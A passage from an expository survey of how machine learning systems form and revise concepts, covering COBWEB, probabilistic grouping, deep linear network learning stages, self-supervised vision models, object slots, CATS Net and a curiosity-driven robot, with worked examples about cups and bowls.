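The program splits the cup category and ends up with something like the human concept of a soup mug. It does this only after seeing a second odd vessel, because a third of the vessels then share a combination of features that neither old category predicts. The result also depends on how the program stores vessels. If it stored each one as a separate leaf, splitting the cup category would also separate the two ordinary cups. The utility would then be only 0.222, and the program would keep two categories.

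### What the list of features contributes

Handles and widths counted equally in this example because the description had one entry for each. If someone adds the feature "can hang from a hook", which is true of exactly the vessels with handles, the first soup bowl fits better with the cups than with the bowls, by 0.587 to 0.453. The vessels are the same, but the new entry in effect doubles the weight of handles. The person who writes the list of features therefore sets the weights that the first four vessels did not determine.

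The same question arises with Fisher's own impressive results. He described US senators by their votes on 14 key issues in 1985, leaving out their parties. COBWEB divided them into two categories that roughly matched liberals and conservatives. Within the conservative category, it formed a smaller one that contained eight of the ten Democrats there, most of them from southern states. None of these categories had a vote that all members shared, so they had the loose structure that Rosch and Mervis found in human categories. But the journal *Congressional Quarterly* had already selected those votes as important.

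COBWEB also grouped 47 cases of soybean disease, described by 35 attributes, into the four diseases that experts recognise, although it needed three passes through the data. In a second test, Fisher included the diagnosis as one more attribute. After ten cases, the program could predict the diagnosis in all the others. The attributes included the colour of lesions on the stem, which someone presumably recorded because it helps to tell diseases apart.

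Fisher found that COBWEB's categories helped most in predicting attributes that were strongly correlated with others. For four attributes, predictions from the categories were worse than always guessing the most common value. COBWEB found human categories without labels, but it started from descriptions that people had written with some idea of what mattered. None of its four operations can create a feature like "handle" from pixels.

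### Groups that grow by probability

COBWEB always makes a definite choice, while a probabilistic learner can calculate how likely each choice is. One common rule for setting the prior probabilities, the Chinese restaurant process, is named after an imagined restaurant where newcomers tend to join crowded tables. It gives each existing group a prior weight equal to its number of members, $n_k$, and gives a new group a weight of $\alpha$. The psychologist John Anderson based a model of human categorization on an equivalent rule around 1990.

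The learner multiplies the prior weight by how well the item's features fit the group. For features with two values, a simple choice is

$$w_k = n_k \prod_i \frac{m_{ik}+1}{n_k+2},$$

where $m_{ik}$ is the number of members of group $k$ that match the new item on feature $i$. The added 1 and 2 stop the learner from treating the features of a small group as certain. For a new group, each feature has a probability of ½.

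With two cups, two bowls and $\alpha = 1$, the soup bowl gets a weight of 2 × ¾ × ¼ = 0.375 for the cups, the same for the bowls and 1 × ½ × ½ = 0.25 for a new group. The learner therefore gives cup, bowl and a new group probabilities of 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%. This resembles human hesitation more than COBWEB's tie does. But the probabilities depend on $\alpha$, which determines how readily the learner adds concepts. At $\alpha = 1.5$ the three options are equally likely, and above that a new group is the most likely. Researchers either set $\alpha$ by hand or estimate it under further assumptions.

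Early choices also influence later ones. If the first soup bowl joined the cups, the second has a 61% chance of doing so too. If the first started its own group, the second has a 31% chance of joining it and only a 26% chance of joining the cups. Order matters because this learner commits to each choice before it sees the next vessel. The rule itself gives a complete grouping of the vessels the same probability whatever order they arrive in. A learner that kept all the vessels in memory could reconsider its earlier choices, but it would need more computation.

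COBWEB can undo some earlier choices by merging and splitting categories, but its results still depend on the order of the examples. Fisher ran it 20 times on random samples from artificial worlds that had one best grouping and one good alternative. When the alternative was nearly as good, the program often produced that grouping instead. Differences between two such learners therefore don't prove that they had different kinds of experience, since they may have received the same examples in a different order.

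### Descendants of COBWEB

Later researchers have tested COBWEB as a model of the mind. Fisher did not present it as one, though a related version was meant to be. Lian, Varma and MacLellan (2024) report in *Cobweb* that COBWEB reproduces classic findings on how people learn categories. They also found that it can behave like two rival psychological models, one in which people compare a new item with a category's average and one in which they compare it with remembered examples. Its tree can do both because the upper levels contain averages and the leaves contain individual items.

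Other versions accept less structured input. *Incremental Concept Formation over Visual Images Without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applies the method to images, and *Incremental and Data-Efficient Concept Formation to Support Masked Word Prediction* (2024) applies it to text, where the program learns to fill in a missing word from the words around it. Only the image version comes close to learning from raw experience.

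Newer formulas can also change when a category splits. *Diffusion Models and Concept Formation* (Wang, Singaravadivelan and MacLellan, 2026) defines category utility as the reduction in uncertainty about an item's features, in bits, and doesn't divide it by the number of categories. By this measure, putting the first soup bowl in its own category scores 1.94 bits and putting it with the cups scores 1.39, so the split comes one vessel earlier. A finer grouping never scores lower on this formula, so a program that uses it needs another way to limit the number of categories.

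Wang and colleagues also argue that diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, contain a similar tree. With enough noise added, all photographs of vessels share a single typical form. With less noise, separate typical forms emerge for cups and bowls, and with very little, each photograph becomes its own type. The researchers equate an intermediate noise level with the level at which people name things, and report that it matches COBWEB's level on collections of handwritten digits and clothing. Both collections consist of single, centred objects from ten kinds that people chose in advance. The tree also describes one trained model at different noise levels, so it doesn't show categories splitting in response to new experience.

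*Brain-Inspired Perspective on Configurations* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that groups similar images, with a single number controlling how finely it divides them. The paper compares the program with infants aged three to four months, who could categorize animal pictures when they saw the whole animal but did poorly with only the outline or only internal details, such as eyes and noses. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the correct categories, the program scored 0.15 with internal details alone, 0.19 with outlines alone and 0.65 with both.

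However, k-means, a standard clustering method from the 1950s and 1960s, showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.18, 0.22 and 0.55. All the methods grouped features from an image network that had already learned from other photographs. The pattern may therefore come from that network or from the pictures rather than from how the program forms its groups.

### How networks learn broad distinctions first

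Neural networks can develop finer categories without an explicit splitting operation. In 2019, Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli worked out mathematically how this happens in deep linear networks, whose layers only compute weighted sums. The network learns a table of which items have which properties. They divide the table into independent patterns, each with a strength $s$ that depends on how much of the table it explains.

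Suppose the items are a cup, a bowl, a knife and a fork. All four belong in a kitchen, the cup and bowl hold liquid, the knife and fork are made of metal, and each item also has one property of its own. What all four have in common then has a strength of √7, or about 2.65. The distinction between vessels and cutlery has a strength of √3, or about 1.73, because it affects more properties than the distinctions within each pair, which have a strength of 1. When a network with one hidden layer starts from very small weights, the part of a pattern it has learned by time $t$ is

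$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0},$$

where $a_0$ is the small starting value and $\tau$ sets the pace of learning. This curve stays nearly flat at first, then rises steeply and levels off at $s$. It reaches half its final height at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right).$$

With $a_0 = 0.01$, the network has half learned what the items have in common at $1.05\tau$, the distinction between vessels and cutlery at $1.49\tau$, and the distinction between cup and bowl at $2.30\tau$. When it has half learned to distinguish vessels from cutlery, it has learned only 16% of the distinction between cup and bowl. For a while, the network has learned much of what vessels have in common but treats cups and bowls as almost the same, and would give a cup some of the properties of a bowl. The stages depend on the hidden layer. A linear network without one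 would learn all these patterns at the same rate.

Psychologists have described a similar order in children, who tend to make broad distinctions before fine ones. But the network's task contains a lot of supervision. Each input identifies an item, and the correct answer is a list of that item's properties. The network forms the category of vessel itself, since nobody labels the cup a vessel, but someone has already separated the kitchen into items and decided which properties to list.

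The network also splits categories for a different reason than COBWEB, which split a category because a new item arrived. The network trains on the same table throughout, and it separates cups from bowls late because that difference explains less of the table.

### Hidden categories in language models

Modern networks are not linear, so it was unclear whether the theory would apply to them. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova et al., 2026) tested part of it in language models. The researchers invented eight entities, with made-up names and properties, and arranged them in a tree of categories so that entities on the same branch shared properties. They then continued training two families of models to predict the next word in ordinary text mixed with sentences about the individual entities. These sentences were about 2 to 4% of the training data and never named the categories.

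To test whether a model had formed the categories, the researchers taught it a new property of one entity and checked whether it predicted the same property for the entity's closest relative. The model predicted this property more strongly than properties that had appeared only with more distant entities. This difference disappeared when the training text contained no shared properties. A clustering program recovered the whole tree from the internal activity of a model with one billion parameters, and nearly all of it from a smaller model. It could not do this before the models were trained on the sentences. Entities with more categories in common had more similar representations, as the theory of linear networks predicts.

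These models formed categories that nobody had labelled. The experiment is artificial, since the trees were small and perfectly regular and every sentence already divided the world into entities and properties. But it shows that a network can form a category that its training text never names, provided that enough of the text depends on that category. With the same amount of text, larger models generalised less along the tree, perhaps because they could memorise each fact separately.

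Sobotka and colleagues also took a model that had learned one tree and trained it on another that put the same eight entities into different groups. The old grouping gradually disappeared, but the model learned the new one less well than a model that had never seen the old one. The researchers think traces of the first grouping interfered with learning the second. People revising a concept may face a similar difficulty, as Rule and Piantadosi suggested about relativity. But the models had a much simpler task, because the new tree used the same entities and sentences of the same form.

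### New categories in a stream of pictures

Unlabelled data often contain both familiar and new kinds of things, and computer scientists treat finding the new ones as a separate task. *Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) describes a version in which a model first learns some categories from labelled pictures, then receives several successive batches of unlabelled pictures, each containing both familiar and new categories. The model has to recognise the familiar categories and group the pictures that belong to new ones, without forgetting the categories it learned earlier.

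Progress on this task is steady but small. *Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) reports gains of 1.26 to 1.74% over earlier methods on three standard image datasets, with larger improvements for new categories in later batches. It measures forgetting and discovery separately, which is sensible because a model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing new, and an overall score might hide this.

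The task is less open-ended than its name suggests. The labelled pictures show the model what sort of grouping people want before it has to find any groups itself, and the main experiments in *Continual Generalized Category Discovery* add the same number of categories in each batch. When the number is unknown, the model can estimate it with the silhouette score, which compares an item's average distance $a$ to its own group with its average distance $b$ to the nearest other group:

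$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The soup bowl scores zero with the cups because it is as close to them as to the bowls. With handles and widths weighted equally, the average for all five vessels is 0.70 if the soup bowl joins the cups and 0.80 if it has its own group. This score therefore favours a third category after one soup bowl, whereas Fisher's measure does so only after two.

The old categories stay the same throughout. The model may have to add "wolf" to a list that already contains "dog", but the meaning of "dog" never changes. The task therefore tests whether a model can add categories, but not whether it can shift, split or merge existing ones.

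### Remembering and forgetting

Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the network learned earlier. The language models in *Latent Taxonomies* lost their categories when the sentences that supported them stopped appearing, whereas people remember that dogs and cats are both animals without daily reminders.

COBWEB is much better at remembering. According to Wang and colleagues, *Explaining Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting Through Incremental Concept Formation* (2025) attributes this to the way the program updates its tables. A new item changes only the counts along its path through the tree, whereas a neural network trained in the usual way adjusts weights that many concepts share.

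But perfect memory also makes it hard to adapt. If COBWEB sees 100 bowls without handles and then, after fashions change, 20 bowls with handles, its table for bowls will show that only 20 out of 120, or 17%, have handles, even though all the recent ones do. Fisher warned that when the regularities in the world change, COBWEB's category tree may become steadily and irreversibly less useful, because the program only makes small local repairs. He suggested that a learner should monitor how well its categories work and reorganise them more thoroughly when they stop working. It would still have to decide whether a run of odd bowls reflects a lasting change or chance.

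### When one kind becomes rare

Levari and colleagues found, using blue dots, that people without feedback widen a category when its members become rare. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), Albrecht and Spektor tested whether a small neural network does the same. They used a long short-term memory network, which keeps some trace of its recent inputs. It learned from labels to separate the upper and lower halves of a range of numbers from 0 to 1, which stood for colours. The halves were equally common in the first 500 items, but 90% of later items came from the lower half.

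The researchers then tested the network without labels on a sequence in which upper items were rare. It recognised almost all items in the common category but only 61% in the rare one. When both categories were equally common, it did about equally well on both. Albrecht and Spektor concluded that the network favours the common category, the opposite of what Levari's participants did.

The comparison is less clear than it looks, because the network learned by reducing its errors against given labels, and people also narrow a rare category when they get feedback. The network received no labels during the test, but its weights had stopped changing by then.

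The boundary also may not have moved at all. Around 100 of the 999 test items should have come from the upper half, but 161 carried the rare label. Albrecht and Spektor generated the labels from a smooth curve, so chance may have given the rare label to some items just below the midpoint. In that case, even a network that kept its boundary at the midpoint would have missed about 40% of the items with the rare label.

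Albrecht and Spektor discuss a psychological theory that does predict what people do. Range-frequency theory says that people judge an item partly by its position between the extremes they have seen and partly by its rank among recent items:

$$J = wR + (1-w)F$$

$R$ is the position, $F$ is the share of recent items below this one, and $w$ is the weight on position. A dot halfway between purple and blue has $R = 0.5$. If half of the dots are blue, $F$ is also 0.5. If only 6% are blue, $F$ rises to 0.94 and, with equal weights, the judgement rises from 0.50 to 0.72, so the dot seems bluer. A machine could apply this formula without labels, so unsupervised learning doesn't prevent it from shifting its judgements as people do.

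The direction in which a category shifts may depend on a detail of the learner that nobody chose for this purpose. If a third ordinary cup joins the first four vessels before the soup bowl is introduced, so that cups outnumber bowls, Fisher's category utility now puts the soup bowl with the bowls, by 0.361 to 0.347, because an odd member disturbs a small category less in total than a large one. The probabilistic rule with $\alpha = 1$ favours the cups, by 0.48 to 0.375, because it gives more weight to larger groups. COBWEB, which uses category utility, therefore leans in the same direction as people without feedback, but the cause is unrelated to how blue a dot seems.

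### Systems that stop learning

To revise a concept, a machine has to keep learning after its initial training. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that current systems learn essentially nothing once they are in use. When the world changes, engineers collect new data, choose a training method and build a new version. Dupoux and colleagues argue that the engineers do much of what we would call learning in a child, including deciding what to pay attention to and when to practise.

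The criticism also applies to self-supervised learning. Someone has to choose the data and design the prediction exercise, and Dupoux and colleagues say both usually take considerable expertise. They have proposed, but not yet built, a system that learns by watching and by acting, with a third component that decides when to do which. For example, this component could direct a camera towards objects that the system predicts poorly. They want to fix its basic rules in advance, as evolution does for animals.

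Systems in use can also adapt to examples in their prompts, which this argument leaves out. Sobotka and colleagues trained two models to group one entity with a second, then gave them prompts in which the first entity's properties matched those of a third. After enough examples, the models predicted that the first entity would share new properties with the third. Their weights did not change, so the new grouping would last only as long as the examples stayed in the prompt. If a user told such a model that soup bowls with handles now count as mugs, it might apply the change consistently for the rest of the conversation, whereas a person who accepted the change would usually still apply it the next day.

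### Why the categories split

The learners described here split categories because doing so helps them predict something, and people do the same. If soup bowls with handles became common, a cook might distinguish them from other bowls because they fit different shelves and are easier to carry. COBWEB splits the cup category for roughly the same reason, but its formula counts every listed feature equally, while the cook cares more about some features than others. Someone could give COBWEB the cook's weights, but it has no needs from which to derive them.

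Heat and temperature are harder, because people separated them to explain what they observed. COBWEB could distinguish the cup of tea from the bath if its list contained both a temperature and the amount of ice that each melts, but then the person who wrote the list would already have mostly separated heat from temperature. If the list contained only thermometer readings, splitting categories could not produce the idea of a quantity of heat. That idea requires a new variable that relates mass to temperature, and COBWEB's only hidden variable is the category an item belongs to. A learner that can introduce other hidden variables might do better, but it would face the problem of identifiability.

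Convention plays no part in these splits, because each learner works alone. Astronomers separated dwarf planets from planets by a vote, and a child usually accepts the distinction because adults make it. In category discovery tasks, human labels are used to judge the results, but after the first labelled pictures, the model receives no further information about how people would group anything. To study convention, researchers could give several COBWEB programs different lists of features and reward them for using the same names for the same vessels. A program might then drop a category that helps its own predictions because none of the others use it.

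## Training experiments on images and simulated worlds

Unlike COBWEB, networks that learn from pixels have to build their own features. But people still choose the images, the training task and the test used to judge whether the network has discovered a concept. Any of these choices can introduce information about the concepts the network is supposed to discover on its own.

### The cat unit

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues asked whether a network could learn to detect faces from unlabeled images. They used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and then rebuild it. It had nine layers and a billion connections, and they trained it on 10 million images from the Internet, using 1,000 machines for three days.

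After training, one unit in the network responded to faces even when they moved, changed size or turned partly away. The network was also sensitive to cat faces and human bodies. DVHARDWARE's *Google artificial brain project learns to recognize cats* reports accuracies of 81.7% for faces, 76.7% for bodies and 74.8% for cats. It also cites Google's Jeff Dean as saying that the system had basically invented the concept of a cat.

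Le and colleagues needed labelled cat pictures to find the cat unit. In an appendix, they compare how the "best cat neuron" responded to cat pictures and to random other pictures. They picked this unit as the best of many, and even in an untrained network the best unit would probably beat chance a little. The accuracy also depends on the mix of test pictures. If two thirds of them showed no cat, a unit that never responded would score 67%.

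Still, the result is stronger than finding cats with a linear probe, which can combine thousands of units. A single unit, formed without labels, separated many cats from other things. It is less certain what such units stood for. The test pictures of human bodies, for example, were black and white and apparently came from a pedestrian-detection collection, so the "body" unit may have been detecting upright figures.

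Le and colleagues concluded that a baby could, in principle, learn to group faces from seeing many of them, without supervision or rewards. But their network's images came from YouTube videos. People film faces and cats because they care about them, and usually keep them in the middle of the frame. A network trained on images from a camera left on a kitchen shelf might never have developed a unit that responds to cats.

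The researchers also trained the network further on labelled pictures from 22,000 ImageNet object categories. It classified 15.8% of pictures correctly, compared with about 9% for the best earlier system. The network had evidently learned something useful from the unlabelled pictures, but people supplied the 22,000 categories.

### Luck and labels

A single network can't show how much of a result is luck. Locatello and colleagues, whose theorem concerned factors that a rotation can mix undetectably, therefore trained thousands. They compared six methods, all based on an autoencoder that squeezes each picture through ten numbers. One of these methods, β-VAE, trains the network to maximise

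$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big[q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the picture and $z$ is the ten numbers. The first term rewards the network for rebuilding the picture accurately. The second penalises it when the numbers for a picture stray from independent bell curves, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The other five methods use different penalties, also meant to make each number represent one factor, such as an object's size or position.

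The study used 12,600 networks, one for each combination of six methods, six strengths, seven sets of pictures and 50 random seeds. A seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. The pictures showed simple objects like small shapes or cars. In three of the sets, the researchers added random colours, noise or backgrounds from Munch's painting *The Scream*.

They used six scores to measure how well the ten numbers matched the factors. One of them, the mutual information gap, takes the two numbers that reveal most about a factor $v$ and compares them:

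$$\frac{I(z_{(1)}; v) - I(z_{(2)}; v)}{H(v)}$$

$I$ is the information, in bits, that a number gives about the factor, and $H(v)$ is the number of bits needed to specify the factor completely. If one number specifies a vessel's width completely and no other number gives any information about it, the gap is 1. If the network has learned the mixtures of width and handle size produced by the earlier 45-degree rotation, both mixtures give the same amount of information about width and the gap is 0, even though width can still be calculated from the two together.

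On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting could score higher than a run with a good one.

Locatello and colleagues tried several ways to recognise the lucky runs without labels, such as measuring how accurately the network rebuilt its pictures, but none was reliable. They also tried choosing the settings on pictures with known factors. With a new seed but the same pictures and score, these settings did at least as well as random ones 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on other pictures, and to 54.9%, close to chance, when the score was also different.

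A researcher can tell that one of these networks has a variable for width only by already knowing the widths. The people who made the pictures chose the factors, and all six scores treat those factors as the correct answer. The networks failed even under easy conditions, with simple objects and few factors. But they date from 2019 and learned only from still pictures. Locatello and colleagues recommended trying video and interaction with objects.

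### Matching views of one picture

Many newer networks learn from pictures without rebuilding them. In DINO, which Mathilde Caron and colleagues introduced in 2021, a program cuts several views out of one photograph and alters their colours. Two copies of a network then process the views. The "teacher" receives only large views, while the "student" also receives small ones. Each copy turns a view into probabilities over thousands of outputs that have no meaning in advance, and the student learns to reduce

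$$L = -\sum_k P_{\text{teacher}}(k)\,\log P_{\text{student}}(k).$$

The training loss is smallest when the student network's probabilities equal the teacher network's. If the teacher receives an image of a whole cup and the student receives only the handle, the student has to assign the handle the same probabilities that the teacher assigns the cup. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. Further adjustments stop both networks from giving every image the same output, which would otherwise be the easiest way to minimize the loss.

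This exercise never compares two different cups, so if their representations end up close together, the cause is the network's inductive bias towards representing similar pictures similarly.

The bias seems to suit ImageNet well. Caron and colleagues gave each test picture the label of the labelled pictures nearest to it, and 78.3% of these labels were correct. In 2023, Nikolas Adaloglou and colleagues used labels only for scoring. Their program sorted ImageNet pictures into clusters, using representations from a self-supervised network. They then matched the clusters to the 1,000 ImageNet categories in the way that gave the highest score. This put 61.6% of pictures in the right category, compared with roughly 0.1% for random sorting. This is strong evidence that a network can distinguish many human categories without labels, although the researchers told the program how many categories to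 look for. The scoring may be too strict, since ImageNet separates more than a hundred breeds of dog and a program loses marks for merging two of them, which most people would not consider a mistake.

Meta's DINOv3, from 2025, is much larger and learned from about 1.7 billion images. A linear classifier trained on its representation names 88.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly. That figure measures how well a simple classifier can learn the categories from the representation using labelled images, so it doesn't show that clusters formed without labels have improved as much.

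The main objection is that people selected the photographs. They built ImageNet by searching for pictures of particular nouns and checking the results. Most of the pictures show one main object, so two views of a picture usually show parts of the same thing, and training a system to match the views in effect trains it to match the object. In a photograph of a crowded kitchen, one view might contain a cup and the other a kettle, and the training would push the system to represent the two similarly. Senthil Purushwalkam and Abhinav Gupta found in 2020 that earlier methods of this kind benefited from clean pictures of single objects.

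A year later, Wouter Van Gansbeke and colleagues found that one such method also worked surprisingly well on photographs of whole scenes, so the objection can't explain all of the success. But people had still chosen what was worth photographing. The same is true of DINOv3's training images, which came from public Instagram posts, with ImageNet pictures mixed in.

### Dividing a scene into objects

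To learn about the objects in a picture of a crowded kitchen, a system first has to separate the cup from the kettle. Object-discovery networks do this with slots, a small set of vectors that compete to represent parts of the picture. The best-known version, slot attention, comes from a 2020 paper, again with Locatello as first author.

A simplified case shows the competition. Suppose half of the patches in a picture belong to a cup and have the value 2, while the rest belong to a bowl and have the value −2. Two slots start with the random values 0.5 and −0.1. Slot $i$, with value $s_i$, claims the share

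$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_i p_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k p_j}}$$

of patch $j$, with value $p_j$. At first, the slot with 0.5 claims 77% of each cup patch and 23% of each bowl patch. Each slot then moves to the weighted average of what it has claimed, which takes the two slots to about 1.07 and −1.07. In the next round, the first slot claims 99% of the cup. In a real network, long lists of numbers replace these single values, and the network learns how to compute and update them. The exercise is to rebuild the picture from the slots.

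Training slots to rebuild pixels worked well on artificial scenes with a few plain objects but much less well on photographs, where a slot can often help rebuild the pixels by collecting everything of one colour instead of a single object. In 2023, Maximilian Seitzer and colleagues trained slots to rebuild DINO's representation of a photograph instead. Their network, DINOSAUR, found objects in everyday photographs, but it also inherited whatever DINO had learned from its training pictures.

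In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), Alexander Rubinstein and colleagues argued that general-purpose segmentation programs now separate objects better than slot-based models do. These programs learned with the help of outlines that people drew, so they are useful to an engineer who needs to find objects but can't show whether a machine would learn to separate them unaided.

Even a network without such help needs a person to decide how many slots it has, or at least how to choose the number. With few slots, a cup and its saucer may share one, and with more, the cup's handle may get its own. Researchers score the result against outlines drawn by people, who usually treat a cup and its handle as one object. Each slot also contains only a particular thing, so to form the concept of a cup, the network would still have to group the contents of slots from different pictures as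 the same kind of thing.

### CATS Net and the labels in its training

In *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues trained a network called CATS Net on pictures that each had a category label. Xinhua reported in March 2026 that the network forms concepts from raw sensory data such as sight and sound (*Chinese researchers create neural network for modeling human concept formation*).

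CATS Net has two modules. The task-solving module receives 2,048 numbers that describe a picture and answers "yes" or "no". The concept-abstraction module receives only 20 numbers, called a concept vector, and computes a gate between 0 and 1 for each number in the task-solving module's input:

$$z = x \odot g$$

Here $x$ is the input, $g$ is the vector of gates, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The module computes further gates for the later layers. If one entry measured handles and had the value 2, and another measured width and had the value 3, gates of 0.9 and 0.1 would turn them into 1.8 and 0.3, so the answer would depend mostly on the handle. A different concept vector would set different gates, and the same network would then detect something else.

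In their main experiment, Guo and colleagues gave each of 1,000 ImageNet categories its own random vector and trained a network to determine whether a picture belonged to a vector's category. They paired half of the pictures with the vector of their own category and half with that of another. Training alternated between adjusting the network and adjusting the vectors. The network's accuracy on new pictures eventually ranged from 86 to 100% across categories, compared with 50% for guessing.

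Labels thus determine how many concepts there are and which pictures belong to each. The 2,048 numbers also depend on labels, because they come from ResNet50, a network already trained to classify labeled ImageNet pictures. Guo and colleagues describe the yes-or-no answers as a supervising signal, but Xinhua's description doesn't mention the labels.

The labels don't specify how the 1,000 vectors should lie relative to each other. On a smaller collection with 100 categories, the vectors formed groups such as people, trees, fruit and furniture, although no label mentioned these groups. Other neighbouring categories shared a similar colour (sweet peppers and sunflowers) or background (mushrooms and snails), or contained things that appear together (palm trees, clouds and the sea). ResNet50's description of the pictures may already have contained much of this structure.

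Accuracy also fell by only about two percentage points, to 94.4%, when the researchers replaced the vectors with random ones and never adjusted them. The network could use a vector as little more than a label. With a single layer in each module, however, accuracy was 79.3% with fixed random vectors and 95.4% with adjustable ones, so a network with little capacity depended much more on a well-organised set of concepts.

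In a further experiment, one network passed a concept to another. A "teacher" network learned 100 categories, and a "student" network learned all of them except one, such as apples. The researchers trained a third network on the 99 shared categories to translate the teacher's vectors into the student's, then used it to translate the vector for the missing category. Over 100 such pairs, each with a different missing category, the student judged pictures of that category correctly 72.9% of the time on average, without having received any labelled pictures of it. But the translator had learned which vectors to match from shared category labels, and two machines that had formed their own categories would not have such labels.

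The experiment also worked when Guo and colleagues replaced the teacher with vectors derived from how words occur in text. In 74.7% of cases, a network recognised a category it had never been trained on. The word vectors therefore worked about as well as a concept from another network.

Some other methods described as "unsupervised" still use labels. The model in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) learns concepts that nobody has named and uses them to classify pictures. In one example, it recognises a bird species by concepts that correspond to its beak and wings. But it learns from pictures labelled with their correct classes, and it builds on a network that other researchers had already trained. It may find beaks partly because it was trained to tell bird species apart, much as the method of Zheng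 and colleagues found sleeve lengths with the help of the label "pullover".

### Concepts that arrive in words

Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, avoid category labels in their own training but start with models that already have a human vocabulary. For each unlabelled picture, a vision-language model called Qwen3-VL writes several descriptions. CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with their captions, then scores each description $c$ by

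$$R(c,x) = \log \frac{e^{\,m(c,x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{\,m(c,x')}},$$

where $m$ measures how well the description fits a picture. The sum covers the picture $x$ itself and the others in a batch of 1,300.

In a batch of two pictures, one of a cup and one of a bowl, the description "a kitchen vessel" fits both equally well, so it scores log ½, or −0.69. If "has a handle" fits the cup with $m = 2$ and the bowl with $m = 0$, it scores −0.13 for the cup. The researchers train Qwen3-VL to prefer the higher-scoring descriptions, then repeat the whole procedure ten times.

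This training used only unlabelled photographs of plants and animals. To test the result, Xiang and colleagues turned the descriptions into a fixed list of concepts, represented each picture by how well it matched every concept, and trained a linear classifier with labels. On photographs of plants and animals, accuracy rose from 71.2% with the original Qwen3-VL to 85.0% after the training. It also rose on medical scans, galaxies and other kinds of pictures not used in the training. The method beat four others that used class labels or names to find their concepts on all eight collections, by an average of 7.4 percentage points over the best of them.

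It also found coloured calibration patches, which were not labelled, in some pictures from a collection of skin photographs. The patches were nearly always beside harmless growths, so a classifier could learn to treat a patch as a sign that a growth was harmless. After the researchers removed the pictures in which their method detected patches, the error rate on malignant growths with patches fell from 74.9% to 59.9%.

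The method discovers which human concepts are useful for a set of pictures. In terms of Rule and Piantadosi's measure, the vocabulary already contains the concepts, and the pictures supply the information to select among them. Scientists often want exactly this, but it doesn't show that a machine could form the concept "has a handle" if people had never talked about handles. Descriptions that set one picture apart also score higher, so in a collection of only plants and animals, a broad concept such as "living thing" scores close to zero, although it is important to people.

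### A curious robot with a tutor

A learner that acts can choose some of its own experience. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) simulated a robot with two wheels, an arm, touch sensors and a 16-by-16-pixel camera. It moved among objects of five shapes and six colours. In each trial, it received a command such as "push forward red pillar" and had 30 steps to carry it out.

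The robot learned to predict its next sensations and to choose movements that earned a reward. Leaving aside expected later rewards, each step was worth

$$r + \eta\, D_{KL}\big[q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big] + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi).$$

The first term, $r$, is the reward for carrying out the command. The second, for curiosity, measures how much an observation changes the robot's estimate of the hidden state of its surroundings, from $p(z)$ to $q(z)$. If both are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, this term is 0.5 when the mean moves by 1 and 2 when it moves by 2, so surprising observations increase the robot's reward. The last term rewards varied movement, and $\eta$ and $\alpha$ are weights.

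Tinker and colleagues trained ten robots on 60 of the 180 possible commands and tested them on the other 120. After 60,000 rounds of training, robots trained with a curiosity term carried out 85.1% of the untrained commands, compared with 41% for robots trained without it. Herald Business compares this to a two-year-old who can fetch the blue cup without having heard the phrase "blue cup". Robots without the curiosity term reached 80.8% after twice as much training, so the term mainly made learning faster. Vocabulary size affected the final result more. With 48 possible commands instead of 180, even robots with the curiosity term carried out only 29% of the untrained ones.

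In another experiment, the researchers swapped the meanings of two commands. The robot had to go near the green pole when it heard "watch magenta pillar", and watch the magenta pillar when it heard "be near green pole". Nine of ten robots followed a U-shaped curve on these commands. They succeeded at first, got worse and later recovered to a higher level than before. Without the swap, success on the same commands rose steadily in all ten robots.

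One robot's internal activity suggests why. Early in training, its representations of the commands showed no clear structure. Halfway through, "watch magenta pillar" was grouped with the other "watch" commands, so the robot had apparently applied the general rule to the exception. By the end, the command had moved to the "be near" group. Children go through a similar stage when they start saying "goed" after having said "went" correctly. The recovery was uneven, though, and final success on the swapped commands ranged from 5 to 90%.

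The robot reorganised its groups when its experience contradicted them, which few of the other systems described here have to do. But that experience was a reward the researchers had defined in advance. "Watch" meant facing an object from between 6 and 10 metres away for six steps, and "be near" meant facing it from less than 6 metres away for five steps without touching it. People asked to draw the line between the two would probably disagree, and might draw it elsewhere for a larger object.

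The robot also heard its command in words at every step, and whenever it achieved any of the possible goals, even the wrong one, a tutor's voice named what it had done. The most successful robots earned curiosity rewards for unexpected words from the tutor as well as for unexpected sights. The groups the researchers examined were representations of the commands, which already consisted of separate words for action, colour and shape.

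The experiment shows how a robot can connect given words to its own actions and combine them in new ways, but not whether it would separate pillars from poles before hearing a name for either. Tinker and colleagues point out that infants spend at least six months looking, moving and interacting with people before they show much command of language. Researchers could give the robot a similar period without voices or commands, then check whether pillars and poles form separate groups in its representation of what it sees and touches.

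## Training experiments on recordings of children's daily lives

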